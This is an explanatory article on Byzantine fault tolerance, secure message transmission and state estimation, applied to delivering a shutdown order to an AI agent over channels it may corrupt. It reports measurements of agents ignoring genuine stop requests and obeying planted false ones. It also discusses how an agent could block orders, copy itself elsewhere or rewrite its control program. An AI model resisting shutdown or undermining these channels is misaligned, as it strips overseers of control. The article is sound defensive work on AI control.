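# Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation when an adversary controls some channels

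## Channels, faults and the problem of a shutdown order that must get through

Byzantine fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving correct results while some of its parts misbehave in any way, including by sending different messages to different recipients. Robust aggregation combines many reported numbers into one so that a few bad ones cannot spoil the result. Both rely on redundancy, which means sending or measuring the same thing over several separate paths and combining what arrives. The number of paths needed depends on how many an adversary controls and what the adversary can do with them.

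The theory of Byzantine faults came out of aircraft control. NASA wanted computers reliable enough to fly airliners that would be unsafe without them. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) described a machine that ran each task on several processors and took a vote on the results. The same project also produced the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) presented in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about an army with traitors among its generals. Robust statistics grew from an older problem, which is that a few extreme readings can pull an average far from the true value.

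### A stop order and its channels

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on rented servers, and its operators may need to stop it. A control program on the servers can end the agent's processes. The operators can reach that program in five ways: through the company's chat system, a flag in a shared database, the cloud provider's console, an automated phone line, or a technician who types the order in at the data centre. Each path delivers "stop" or "continue". The agent uses the chat system and the database all day. It has work to finish, so it may have a reason to keep a stop order from arriving.

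A shutdown order normally has several paths. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off at a single point, and that companies are experimenting with layered ways to stop them.

A *channel* is any path that carries a value, whether an order or a sensor reading, from its *source* (here, the operators) to the *receiver* that acts on it (the control program). The *aggregator* is the rule that turns the reported values into one, together with the device that runs it. An *honest* channel passes on exactly what the source sent or what it measured, and any other channel is *corrupt*. The number of channels is *n*, and *f* is the greatest number of them that the designers assume to be corrupt, an assumption they have to defend. Here *n* is five, but the channels need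 to be counted with care, because if one stolen password opens both the chat system and the database, a thief who has it controls two channels.

### The shutdown problem

Most work on stopping AI agents starts a step later, once the order has arrived. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the shutdown problem for agents that maximise a utility function, which is a numerical score over outcomes. They wanted a function under which the agent

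1. shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent the press,
3. does not try to cause the press,
4. builds other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. If shutting down scores too low compared with carrying on, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its operators. A correction term can make the two cases equal in expectation, but an agent with that correction would not make even the smallest sacrifice to keep its successors stoppable, and it could still gain by getting the button pressed whenever events went badly for it. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

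In their model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The first action can change the probability of a press, but the agent always observes a press if one happens. A stop order sent over real channels might not arrive.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the task, without a shutdown button, as designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. It drops the ban on agents causing their own shutdown, since an agent heading for a catastrophe might do well to invite it. Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as arguments for existential risk require. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would go badly, and an agent that cares at all about human preferences has reason to heed it.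 If that is right, fewer agents will want to block the order, but it must still reach them before they can obey it.

### Kinds of fault, from mild to severe

The mildest fault that matters here is a crash. The phone line goes dead, and nothing comes through it again.

An omission fault is more selective. In *The power of the adversary*, the computer scientist Ittai Abraham (2019) classifies it as a fault in which the adversary decides message by message what to drop, without the corrupted party's knowledge. A chat filter that passes all routine traffic and discards only stop orders would fit this description, and a daily test message would not detect the fault.

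The next kind of fault is a value that is wrong but consistent. The operators send "stop", but everyone who reads the database flag sees "continue". Abraham has no separate class for this, but *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) distinguishes failures that any two users perceive in the same way from failures that they perceive differently.

A channel with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. If the agent runs in two data centres, each with its own control program, the channel can deliver "stop" to one and "continue" to the other, even after a year of flawless drills. This can happen without malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1.

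Each kind of fault includes the milder ones, so a design that withstands Byzantine faults withstands all of them. Relying on a design for milder faults is dangerous when Byzantine faults can occur. If channels can only crash or drop messages, none can create a false order, so the control program can act on the first "stop" it receives, and one working channel out of five is enough. If even one channel can send a false order, the same rule lets whoever controls that channel halt the agent at will. Lamport and colleagues observed that engineers often assume a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly, and that they cannot make this assumption when a system must be extremely reliable.

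The difference between a consistent lie and a Byzantine one matters only when a channel reports to two or more control programs, because the channel can then send them conflicting values. Designers need more redundancy in that case.

### Silence and time limits

The control program receives no "stop" when there is no stop order, as on most days, and also when somebody has cut the line.

Whether it can tell these apart depends on timing. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, defines a synchronous system as one where every message arrives within a known time limit. In an asynchronous system, every message arrives eventually, but the adversary can delay it by any finite amount.

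In a synchronous system, a receiver can detect a missing message if messages are sent on a schedule. Suppose the operators send "continue" every minute, on the minute, each message takes at most μ to generate and deliver, and the two clocks differ by at most τ. Lamport and colleagues showed that a message due at time *T* on the sender's clock then arrives by *T* + μ + τ on the receiver's. If μ is five seconds and τ is one, a control program that has received nothing by six seconds past the minute can conclude that the operators withheld the message or that something between them and it has failed.

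The control program still needs a default for when no order arrives. The generals in the 1982 story retreat in that case. Axios reports that OpenAI's human responders must similarly pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anyone who can cut enough lines can halt the agent if the program's default is "stop", or keep it running if the default is "continue".

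Asynchronous systems have no deadlines, so a process cannot tell whether another has died or is just very slow, as Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) pointed out in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. They proved that no asynchronous agreement protocol can guarantee a decision if one process may stop without warning, even when the network delivers every message correctly. If the control program has reports from four of its five channels and waits for the fifth, one dead channel can hold up the decision forever. Protocols therefore often act on *n* − *f* reports, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019) explains. But the *f* missing reports may all come from honest channels that were slow, while every corrupt channel reported promptly.

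Real networks fall somewhere between synchronous and asynchronous. A ten-minute limit on message delivery will probably always hold, but the agent can then keep running for up to ten more minutes before anyone can conclude anything from silence. If the limit is a tenth of a second, it will sometimes fail, and an honest order that arrives late will count as missing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* studies networks between the two extremes, including one that behaves asynchronously until some unknown moment and keeps to its time limit afterwards. Protocols for this setting typically never reach a wrong decision, though they may reach none until the network recovers. That tradeoff is reasonable for a database, but a stop order may be worthless by then.

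### Blocked orders and false orders

A shutdown mechanism fails if the agent keeps running after its operators send "stop", or if it halts when nobody has sent "stop". A false stop can do serious damage, for example when the agent is halfway through moving a company's records, and operators who suffer enough false stops will be tempted to disconnect the mechanism.

Each of the simplest rules protects against one failure, a blocked order or a forged one, at the expense of the other. If the control program halts the agent when any channel carries "stop", an adversary must silence all five channels to block an order but needs only one to forge it. If the program waits for all five to carry "stop", an adversary needs only one channel to block an order but all five to forge it. Rules between these two can prevent both failures if enough channels are honest.

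Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured both failures in current AI agents. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a stop request partway through, and recorded what the model did next. In one set of runs the request arrived as plain text, with no way to check who had sent it. They also planted false requests inside the files and query results that agents read during a task, 32 for each model. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

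| Model | Did not stop on a genuine request | Stopped on a false request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The models that obey genuine shutdown requests most reliably also tend to be the easiest to stop with a false one, though DeepSeek does fairly well on both counts. The false-stop figures may be too high, because every planted request used the wording that models obeyed most readily when the request was genuine.

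When Biyani and colleagues gave the agents a tool for checking the sender's signature, Qwen's failures to stop fell from 47.5% to 11.7% and Fable 5's from 23.0% to zero, though DeepSeek's rose slightly, to 8.5%. A signature shows only who sent the order. In replayed sessions from real software developers, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Extra channels would not help in those cases, because the agent had already received the order and carried on anyway. If a control program outside the agent receives the order and ends the agent's processes, shutdown no longer requires the agent's consent, but the agent can still interfere with the channels or the control program.

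### Worst-case guarantees and failure probabilities

Results about Byzantine faults guarantee that the receiver ends with the right value for every set of at most *f* corrupt channels, whatever those channels do. With five channels and *f* = 2, there are sixteen such sets (one with no corrupt channel, five with one, ten with two). The guarantee must hold for all sixteen, against every mixture of false and missing values, so a single counterexample refutes it, even an unlikely one.

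Suppose each of the five channels fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, and the control program follows the majority. The program can go wrong only if three or more channels fail together, which happens about once in 100,000 orders. This probability assumes that the channels fail independently. An adversary who can corrupt any three channels makes failure certain, however rarely each channel fails by chance.

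The aircraft engineers arrived at worst-case reasoning because of a proposed requirement that the chance of a life-threatening computer failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. Wensley and colleagues pointed out that nobody can confirm so small a rate by testing. They also could not estimate the chance that a broken clock would show two healthy clocks different wrong times in the most harmful combination. So they decided that no condition of unknown probability could be allowed to bring the system down, and they designed for the worst possible behaviour of a failed part even where it seemed "unrealistically malicious".

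This splits the reliability claim into a proof that covers every case with up to *f* faults and an estimate, based on component failure rates, of the chance of more than *f*. The proof does not apply beyond *f* faults, and Fischer and colleagues remark that faults that are frequent or severe enough will overwhelm any protocol. For aircraft parts, the estimate is ordinary engineering because the parts wear out at measurable rates. If the agent picks which channels to corrupt, there is no such rate, and the designers have to justify *f* by working out what the agent can reach.

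## One trusted receiver: more than twice as many channels as corrupt ones

Suppose there is one control program, and the agent cannot tamper with it. The operators are honest and send the same order through every channel, and messages arrive within a known time limit. The adversary controls at most *f* of the *n* channels, and the control program does not know which.

### Majority vote

Suppose the control program halts the agent when at least *k* channels carry "stop". The adversary can put a false "stop" on *f* channels, so *k* has to be at least *f* + 1. It can also block a genuine order on *f* channels, which leaves *n* − *f* to carry it, so *k* can be at most *n* − *f*. Some value of *k* meets both conditions only if *f* + 1 ≤ *n* − *f*, which is the same as *n* > 2*f*.

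With five channels, two of them corrupt, *k* has to be three, and the rule is a majority vote. A genuine "stop" arrives on at least three channels whatever the other two do, and a false one arrives on at most two. With seven channels, two of them corrupt, *k* can be three, four or five, so the designers can choose whether to guard more against blocked orders or forged ones. At *k* = 3, an adversary would need five channels to block an order but only three to forge one.

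Silencing a channel is often easier than forging orders on it. If the adversary can silence *b* channels but forge orders on only *g* of them, the same reasoning gives *n* > *b* + *g*. Five channels are then enough when the adversary can silence three and forge orders on one of those three, provided the program halts the agent once two matching orders arrive.

This works only if the channels are separate. In a network, each channel is a chain of machines, and one corrupt machine corrupts the whole chain. Deligios and Liu-Zhang, in *Synchronous Perfectly Secure Message Transmission with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, therefore count only paths that have no machine in common, so if all five of the company's paths run through one gateway, *n* is one. By Karl Menger's 1927 theorem, the greatest number of such paths equals the smallest number of machines whose removal cuts the sender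 off from the receiver.

### Why no rule does better

Take four channels, two of them corrupt, and compare two situations:

| | Chat | Database | Console | Phone line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators send "stop"; console and phone line are corrupt | stop | stop | continue | continue |
| Operators send "continue"; chat and database are corrupt | stop | stop | continue | continue |

The control program receives the same four reports in both cases. Any rule that depends only on the reports therefore gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

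The argument works whenever *n* ≤ 2*f*, because the channels can then be split into two groups of at most *f*, and either group could be the corrupt one. A program that chooses at random still errs at least half the time in one of the two situations, because if it halts the agent with probability *p* on these reports, it errs with probability 1 − *p* in the first situation and *p* in the second. Asking the operators to confirm does not help either, since the corrupt channels can carry the reply the operators would have given if they had sent the other order.

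This proof assumes that the adversary can imitate the operators. If the operators sign their orders and the agent cannot obtain the signing key, a corrupt channel can drop an order but cannot invent one, so one honest channel is enough. Signatures help less with sensors, because a compromised sensor will put a valid signature on a false reading.

### Without a time limit

In an asynchronous system, honest messages arrive eventually but have no deadline, so the control program can count on receiving only *n* − *f* reports. If it decides once those arrive, up to *f* of them may be false, leaving as few as *n* − 2*f* true ones. The true reports are certain to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

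Five channels are then too few if two are corrupt, because the program decides on three reports and two of them may be false. With six channels, it decides on four reports, which can split two against two, as in the table. Seven channels are enough, because at least three of the five reports are true.

A program that can wait indefinitely needs fewer channels. It accepts a value once *f* + 1 channels have reported it. A false value never gets that many reports, and the true value eventually does if *n* > 2*f*, because each false report uses up one of the *f* faults and leaves one fewer channel that could stay silent. If *f* = 2 and a program with five channels has received one true report of "stop" and two false reports of "continue", both remaining channels must be honest, so their reports will arrive and bring "stop" to the required three.

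Five channels, two of them corrupt, still guarantee that a stop order gets through, but the adversary decides when. If there is a deadline, honest channels that miss it don't help. When *d* honest channels can be late, the program needs *n* > 2*f* + *d*, or *n* > 3*f* if *d* = *f*. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 2, one late honest channel is enough to make the order miss the deadline.

Storing the order for the control program to look up later still requires *n* > 3*f*, even when there is time to wait. Suppose the operators write "stop" to six servers, two of them corrupt, and leave once four have confirmed. Those four may include both corrupt servers. When the control program checks, it too can wait for only four replies. These may come from the two corrupt servers, which return "continue", and the two that the order has not yet reached, which still hold "continue". All four replies agree, so the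 program has no reason to wait for the others.

In general, the servers that confirmed and the servers that reply share at least *n* − 2*f* members, up to *f* of which may be corrupt. The two groups are certain to share an honest server only if *n* > 3*f*. *Minimal Byzantine Storage*, by Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin, describes a storage protocol that needs 3*f* + 1 servers.

### Keeping the order secret

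In a majority vote, the operators send the order openly through every channel, so an agent that controls one channel can read it. If chat delivers in a second and the technician takes ten minutes, the agent may learn of the order well before a third copy arrives. It could use the time to copy itself elsewhere or attack the channels that have not yet delivered. Hiding the content helps only if the operators also send messages when they have no stop order to give, such as a "continue" every minute. Otherwise the agent can infer the order from the arrival of any message.

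*Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993) studies how to send a message so that it always arrives correctly and the adversary learns nothing about it. The adversary can read and alter everything on up to *f* channels and has unlimited computing power, and the sender and receiver share no secret key. With a shared key, the operators could encrypt the order, so the problem matters most when the agent may have found the key on the servers where it runs.

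Kurosawa and Suzuki, in *Truly Efficient 2-Round Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Scheme*, report the 1993 results for networks with a time limit, and Deligios and Liu-Zhang give the figures for secrecy without one:

| Requirement | With a time limit | Without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives correctly | *n* > 2*f* | *n* > 2*f*, with no deadline |
| It also stays secret, and only the operators send | *n* > 3*f* | *n* > 3*f* |
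| It also stays secret, and both ends send | *n* > 2*f* | *n* > 3*f* |

The standard way to hide an order is to spread it over the channels as points on a curve. In this example, 1 stands for "stop", 0 stands for "continue", and all arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. To guard against one corrupt channel, the operators pick a random slope, say 3, and draw a straight line that equals the order's value at *x* = 0. For "stop", the line is 1 + 3*x*. Channel 1 carries the line's height at *x* = 1, channel 2 carries its height at *x* = 2, and so on. Four channels therefore carry 4, 0, 3 and 6.

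Someone who sees only the 3 on channel 3 learns nothing about which command was sent. That value fits "stop" with a slope of 3 and "continue" with a slope of 1, and both slopes were equally likely. If the adversary changes the 0 on channel 2 to a 1, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the four, so the control program recovers "stop". With only three channels, the same change leaves 4, 1 and 3. The line through the first and third points gives "stop", the line through the first and second gives "continue", and the program cannot tell which is right.

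A receiver can correct *f* lies only if any two orders put different values on more than 2*f* channels. If they differ on 2*f* or fewer, the adversary can change half of those channels to the values for the other order, which recreates the tie. Plain copies of "stop" and "continue" differ on all *n* channels, so *n* > 2*f* is enough. Secrecy reduces that difference because the values on any *f* channels must be compatible with either order. Two orders can then differ on at most *n* − *f* channels, so the receiver needs *n* − *f* > 2*f*, or *n* > 3*f*. Five channels can keep a one-way order both secret and correct against one corrupt channel, but two corrupt channels require seven.

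If the control program can answer, *n* > 2*f* is enough again. In an early construction that Deligios and Liu-Zhang describe, the operators first send a random number, called a pad, spread over the channels as above. If the points do not fit on one curve, the control program sends back everything it received, on every channel, and the operators take the majority of each value. They can then identify at least one channel that altered its point, drop it, and try again with a new pad. After at most *f* failures, a pad gets through. The operators add it to the order and send the sum openly on every channel, since the sum is useless to anyone without the pad.

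The adversary's changes always fall on the same channels, and the two-message scheme of Kurosawa and Suzuki uses this to expose them together from a batch of messages. An earlier scheme needed about as little traffic per bit of secret, but only by sending exponentially many secrets at once, so its total traffic and computation both grew exponentially with the number of channels. Kurosawa and Suzuki's scheme avoids both kinds of growth. The receiver sends the first message, so a control program that receives orders could send it before there is any order to give, and the order would then take only one message.

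Without a time limit, secrecy needs *n* > 3*f* even when both ends send. Suppose there are only 3*f* channels, split into three equal groups. The control program must be able to decide without the third group, which may be dead. Because of secrecy, the traffic on the first group fits either order, so the second group determines the decision. An adversary that controls the second group and delays the third can therefore choose the answer. Plain copies avoid this weakness because the first group would carry "stop" and the second "continue", and the conflict would be a reason to wait for the third. The 3*f* bound applies to protocols that never deliver a wrong value. *n* > 2*f* is enough for protocols that may do so with negligible probability, which *On the Communication Complexity of Reliable and Secure Message Transmission* (Choudhury and Patra, 2011) calls statistical.

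The operators may not know in advance whether the network will deliver messages within its time limit. Deligios and Liu-Zhang showed that a single protocol can be perfectly secure against *f*<sub>s</sub> corrupt channels when messages are on time and *f*<sub>a</sub> when they are not if and only if 2*f*<sub>a</sub> + *f*<sub>s</sub> < *n*. With seven channels, one protocol can withstand three corrupt channels when messages are on time, and another can withstand two when they are late, but no protocol can do both, because 2 × 2 + 3 is not less than 7. The designers have to choose between a protocol that withstands three when messages are on time and one when they are late, and a protocol that withstands two in either case. Both protocols lose every guarantee if the sender or the receiver departs from the protocol, so adding channels cannot protect a control program that the agent can rewrite.

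### When the channels are sensors

Operators also rely on sensors to know what a machine is doing. Honest sensors often measure different things, so the receiver cannot simply count matching reports. Control engineers call working out a system's condition from partly falsified readings *secure state estimation*. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) mentions the Stuxnet worm, which could corrupt readings from industrial equipment, and earlier work by some of the same researchers showing that an attacker can make drivers lose control by deceiving the speed sensors of their anti-lock brakes.

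The usual model describes the system's condition at time *t* by a list of numbers, the state *x*(*t*), and has two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)

The matrix *A* gives the law of motion, *C* describes what each sensor measures, *y* holds the readings, and *a* is what the adversary adds. The entries of *a* are zero for honest sensors and can take any value for the others.

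*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) gives a small example that amounts to an object moving along a line at constant speed. The state is the object's position *p* and speed *v*, and *p* grows by *v* at each step. Sensor 1 measures *p* + 2*v*, sensor 2 measures *p*, and sensor 3 measures *p* + *v*. Two successive readings from any uncorrupted sensor are enough to work out *p* and *v*.

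A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) calls a system *s*-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any *s* sensors. The receiver can always recover the state despite *f* attacked sensors if and only if the system is 2*f*-sparse observable. Suppose two states each explain the readings with at most *f* attacked sensors. Then at most 2*f* sensors conflict with either state, and the remaining sensors fit both. If the remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they do not, the adversary can split the others between two different states, with at most *f* matching each, so the receiver cannot tell which state is true.

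No system is observable without sensors, so *n* must exceed 2*f* here too, but that is not always enough. If four of five sensors measure only speed and the fifth measures position, an adversary who controls the fifth can hide where the object is. Copies of an order are the easiest case because each honest channel carries the whole order.

Finding the state can be slow even when only one state fits the readings. The receiver may have to consider every set of sensors the adversary could control, and if five of 20 sensors are attacked, there are 15,504 such sets. Shoukry and colleagues built a solver that rules out many of these sets without trying each one.

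These results usually assume that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) explains that taking over a sensor takes longer than making an estimate, and that an attacker will probably keep any sensor it takes over. With a fixed set, the receiver can treat each sensor's recent history as entirely honest or entirely suspect. An attacker that switches targets, controlling two of five sensors at a time, could put a false reading into every sensor's history within three steps.

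### A claim to correct more than half

Liu claims that the receiver can correct the state even when the adversary holds half the sensors or more, provided the system is *f*-sparse observable. Earlier results required 2*f*-sparse observability. Liu considers every set of *f* sensors that might be the attacked one and computes the state from the rest. One of those sets is the attacked one, so the resulting list of states includes the true state.

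But the receiver still has to pick out the true state, which can be hard. In Liu's example, the object starts at position 1 with speed 2, and the adversary adds 2 to every reading from sensor 1 and adds 3 to every reading from sensor 2. Sensor 3's readings give the true state, while sensor 1's give position 3 and sensor 2's give position 4, all with speed 2. Liu acknowledges that the receiver cannot find the true state if it appears only once on such a list.

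Liu offers two ways to choose. The first is to look for a state that appears repeatedly when the receiver leaves out more sensors than the adversary holds, which requires a system that can spare them. The second is to keep only candidates whose successive states follow the law of motion. In the example, the system has no sensors to spare for the first method, and the second eliminates no candidates, because an object at position 3 or 4 moves the same way as one at position 1. The attacker did not need to know any equations to do this. Ballotta and colleagues note that the dynamics of some power network models can also make a constant false offset impossible to separate from the true state unless the number of attacked sensors is limited.

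The methods do work against uncoordinated attacks. In one of Liu's tests, the adversary adds unrelated signals to four of six sensors, and both methods recover the state exactly. Liu also proves that the methods fail when the false readings support a common false state often enough, or a false path that obeys the law of motion. He considers this very hard to arrange, since the adversary generally has to know the system's equations and solve for suitable readings. It is reasonable to assume that some attackers can't do this, but the methods are not guaranteed to work against all attackers.

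The receiver does not know which *f* sensors are attacked, so two possible explanations of its readings can involve different sensors. Liu reasons instead that any two possible attacks involve the same *f* sensors, because the attacked set never changes. This is why he disagrees with earlier work, which allowed for 2*f*. When the channels carry copies of an order, the adversary has no equations to solve. If it controls three of five channels, it only has to make all three carry "continue".

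## Several receivers that must agree: more than three times as many processes as corrupt ones

Suppose the agent runs in two data centres, each with its own control program. Either both programs should halt it or neither should. If only one did, half the company's records could be left in the wrong place, and the copy still running might restart the halted one.

If the operators are honest and more than 2*f* channels lead to each program, each program can find the right order by taking its own majority vote, so both act alike without communicating. A second receiver creates a problem when the source of a value may be corrupt, because the source can send each receiver a different value.

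For example, five monitors might watch the agent, and each reports "stop" or "continue" to both programs, which follow the majority. The four honest monitors are split evenly. The fifth is corrupt and reports "stop" to program A and "continue" to program B. A counts three to two for stopping, and B counts three to two for continuing. Each decision is defensible because the honest monitors disagreed, but the agent halts in one data centre and keeps running in the other.

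This could not happen if both programs counted the same five reports. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, called the necessary condition interactive consistency. It requires all honest processes to end with the same list of values, one for each process, in which the entry for each honest process is the value it really holds. Whatever rule they all then apply to the list, they get the same result. A *process* is any machine that sends, receives and computes, so the monitors and the control programs are all processes.

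Pease and colleagues' paper proved that it takes four processors to withstand one fault, and more than 3*f* processors to withstand *f* faults. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could withstand one fault.

### The Byzantine Generals Problem

The processes can build their list one entry at a time, so the task comes down to getting one process's value to all the others. Lamport and colleagues describe a commanding general who sends an order to *n* − 1 lieutenants. Up to *f* of these *n* generals are traitors, and the commander may be one of them. In the terms used here, the commander is the source and the lieutenants are the receivers. The problem is to find a procedure that meets two conditions:

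1. Agreement: all honest receivers obey the same order.
2. Validity: if the source is honest, every honest receiver obeys the order it sent.

Agreement and validity are each easy to meet alone. If receivers always halt the agent, they agree but fail validity because they ignore the source. Receivers that follow the source's commands satisfy validity, but a corrupt source can make them disagree by sending them different commands. When the source is honest, validity implies agreement, so agreement is a separate requirement only when the source is corrupt.

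The receivers may exchange as many messages as they like. Any message between two honest processes arrives unaltered and on time, and its recipient knows who sent it. Real lines can fail, but Lamport and colleagues point out that a process cannot tell a failed line from a failed process at the other end, so *f* has to include both kinds of fault.

### Three processes cannot withstand one fault

Let the operators' console be the source and programs A and B the receivers. One of the three may be corrupt. The console sends each program an order, and each program then tells the other what it received. The table shows what an honest program hears in three situations:

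| | A hears from the console | A hears from B | B hears from the console | B hears from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is corrupt; the console orders "stop" | stop | continue | | |
| The console is corrupt | stop | continue | continue | stop |
| A is corrupt; the console orders "continue" | | | continue | stop |

When B is corrupt, the console is honest, so validity requires A to halt the agent. A receives the same messages when the console is corrupt, so it halts the agent in that case too. When A is corrupt, validity requires B to let the agent continue. B receives the same messages in this case as when the console is corrupt, so it lets the agent continue in both. A corrupt console can therefore make A halt the agent while B keeps it running, which breaks agreement.

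With three processes, an honest one may be able to detect that one of the other two is corrupt, but it cannot tell which, because either could be making the other look corrupt (Roughgarden, 2021).

Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose a protocol let six processes withstand two faults. Three machines could run it, with the source and one receiver on the console, two receivers on A and two on B. One corrupt machine would corrupt only two of the six processes, so the protocol would still work. A and B could each obey the order their simulated receivers settled on, so three machines would withstand one fault, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every *n* from three to 3*f*, because the processes can always be divided into three groups of at most *f*.

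Approximate agreement also needs more than 3*f* processes. Suppose the console orders a time for some action, and the programs only have to act within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the ordered time if the console is honest. Lamport and colleagues show that three processes could use any solution to this easier problem to solve the original one. The console sends 1:00 to mean "stop" and 2:00 to mean "continue". A program that settles on 1:10 or earlier halts the agent, and one that settles on 1:50 or later lets it continue. A program with a time in between copies the other's decision, or lets the agent continue if the other has not decided either. Two honest programs' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so they cannot decide in opposite ways.

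### A rigorous proof

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of the three-generals argument, although its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors.

The argument above covers only one exchange of messages. A and B could then query each other and the console, so a full proof has to show that the corrupt process can keep its reports consistent however long the queries continue. Pease and colleagues proved this by specifying every possible report, report of a report and so on, in each of the three situations. Their proof holds even if the processes exchange messages forever.

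Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) found a much simpler method in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*. They assume, for contradiction, that a protocol for the console, A and B exists. They then connect two copies of each machine in a ring, in the order console, A, B′, console′, A′, B. The console receives the order "stop" and console′ receives "continue". Every machine has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as it would in a group of three, so none of them can detect the ring.

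Now consider three pairs of neighbours:

- The first console and A behave exactly as they would in a group of three where B was corrupt and was simulating the other four machines. The console is honest and orders "stop", so A halts the agent.
- B′ and console′ behave as they would if A were corrupt. The console is honest and orders "continue", so B′ lets the agent continue.
- A and B′ behave as they would if the console were corrupt. Both programs are honest, so they must do the same thing.

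These three requirements contradict each other, so the protocol cannot exist. The number of messages doesn't matter, because the ring can run for as long as the protocol does. The same argument covers larger groups if each machine in the ring is replaced by a set of at most *f* processes.

The proof requires that a corrupt machine can simulate four machines at once. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) explains that, in general, the bound holds if the adversary can simulate *n* + *f* processes. This is normally easy, but unforgeable signatures stop the adversary from simulating an honest process convincingly. Proof of work, which makes each participant use computing power, can limit how many processes the adversary simulates.

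Fischer, Lynch and Merritt also proved that the network's connectivity must be at least 2*f* + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of processes whose removal would cut the network into separate parts. If 2*f* processes carry all the traffic between two parts of the network, half of them may be corrupt, and a receiver faces the same tie as one with 2*f* channels. A ring of ten processes has a connectivity of two, so it cannot withstand even one fault, although ten is well over 3*f* = 3. Dolev had already shown in *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) that *n* > 3*f* and a connectivity of at least 2*f* + 1 are together enough for agreement.

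The same two bounds apply to keeping clocks synchronised. Receivers need synchronised clocks to tell when a process has failed to send a message, so without signatures, it takes more than 3*f* processes to maintain even the time limit that these protocols rely on.

### The oral-message algorithm with four processes

Add a third control program, C. It doesn't need an agent to control, and a small machine that only relays messages would do. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm for one fault has three steps:

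1. The console sends its order to A, B and C.
2. Each program tells the other two what it received.
3. Each program obeys the majority of the three values it now has. An agreed default, here "continue", replaces any missing value and settles any tie.

They call these oral messages because the sender has complete control over the content. A process can say anything about what it heard from another. The table shows what happens when C is corrupt and when the console is:

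| | From the console | From the other programs | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C is corrupt; the console orders "stop"** | | | |
| A | stop | B: stop; C: continue | stop |
| B | stop | A: stop; C: continue | stop |
| **The console is corrupt** | | | |
| A | stop | B: continue; C: stop | stop |
| B | continue | A: stop; C: stop | stop |
| C | stop | A: stop; B: continue | stop |

When C is corrupt, A and B each have two true reports of the order, which outvote C's false one. When the console is corrupt, all three programs are honest, because there is only one fault. They relay their orders truthfully, so all three have the same values and take the same majority. They therefore obey the same order, though the console can influence which one.

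### More than one fault

One round of relaying is not enough against two faults, even with more processes. Suppose there are six control programs, A to F, and the console and F are corrupt. The console sends "stop" to A, B and C and "continue" to D and E. After the honest programs relay their orders, each has three "stop" values and two "continue" values, and F supplies the sixth. F sends "stop" to A, which then has a four-to-two majority for "stop". F sends "continue" to B, which then has a tie, so B follows the default and lets the agent continue.

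The programs therefore need to agree on what F claimed to have received. This is the generals problem again, with F as the source, one process fewer, and one fault fewer to worry about if the console is corrupt. The general algorithm, OM(*f*), applies this idea repeatedly. In OM(0), the source sends its order and each receiver uses what it gets. For larger *f*:

1. The source sends its order to every receiver.
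2. Each receiver acts as the source in OM(*f* − 1) to pass the value it got on to the other *n* − 2 receivers.
3. Each receiver takes the majority of the *n* − 1 values it now has, counting its own.

If *n* > 3*f*, the honest receivers agree even when the source is corrupt. In that case, at most *f* − 1 of the *n* − 1 receivers are corrupt. Since *n* − 1 > 3(*f* − 1), OM(*f* − 1) has enough processes to work. It gives all honest receivers the same value for each relayed report, even a report from a corrupt receiver. They therefore have identical lists and take the same majority.

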